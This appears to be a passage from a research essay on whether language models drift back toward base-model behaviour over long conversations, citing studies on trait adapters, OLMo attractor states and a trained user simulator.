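The direction of drift would matter more than its size, because a base model might also drift far if its text stops reflecting the speaker's aims, the weakness that Kang and colleagues describe.

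None of the long-conversation studies described here includes this control. The openness researchers came close in a separate test, where they averaged the weights of a base model and its chat version. Their trait adapters still worked on a model only 25 percent of the way from base to chat. Closer to the base model, the results got worse, either because the adapters stopped working or because the model could no longer answer multiple-choice questions. The test didn't measure whether the trait changes lasted through a conversation.

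*models have some pretty funny attractor states* suggests that long conversations between copies of a chat model push it back towards base-model behaviour, such as endless repetition. It reports that, of several OLMo training checkpoints tested, the earliest looked most like a base model. If the repetition came from the base model, more training should have weakened it. But a reader measured how much the transcripts could be compressed, a rough sign of repetition, and the results don't fit this very well. For Olmo 3 7B, the compression ratio was 22 after 1,000 steps of SFT and 46 after 43,000. Some of the loops also consisted of empty assistant phrases such as thanks, which look more like the assistant character repeating itself than a return to the base model. The reader's list of runs doesn't include a raw base model.

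Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) provide a third partial substitute in *Flipping the Dialogue*. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on the human side of about 344,000 chatbot conversations, and the resulting model kept to the role of a user better than prompted chat models did. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. A simulator failed if it then started answering the question itself. Training on users' messages can evidently produce a character that resists slipping into the assistant's role, but this model had its own post-training, so the result doesn't show how long a raw base model would keep a character that came only from a prompt.
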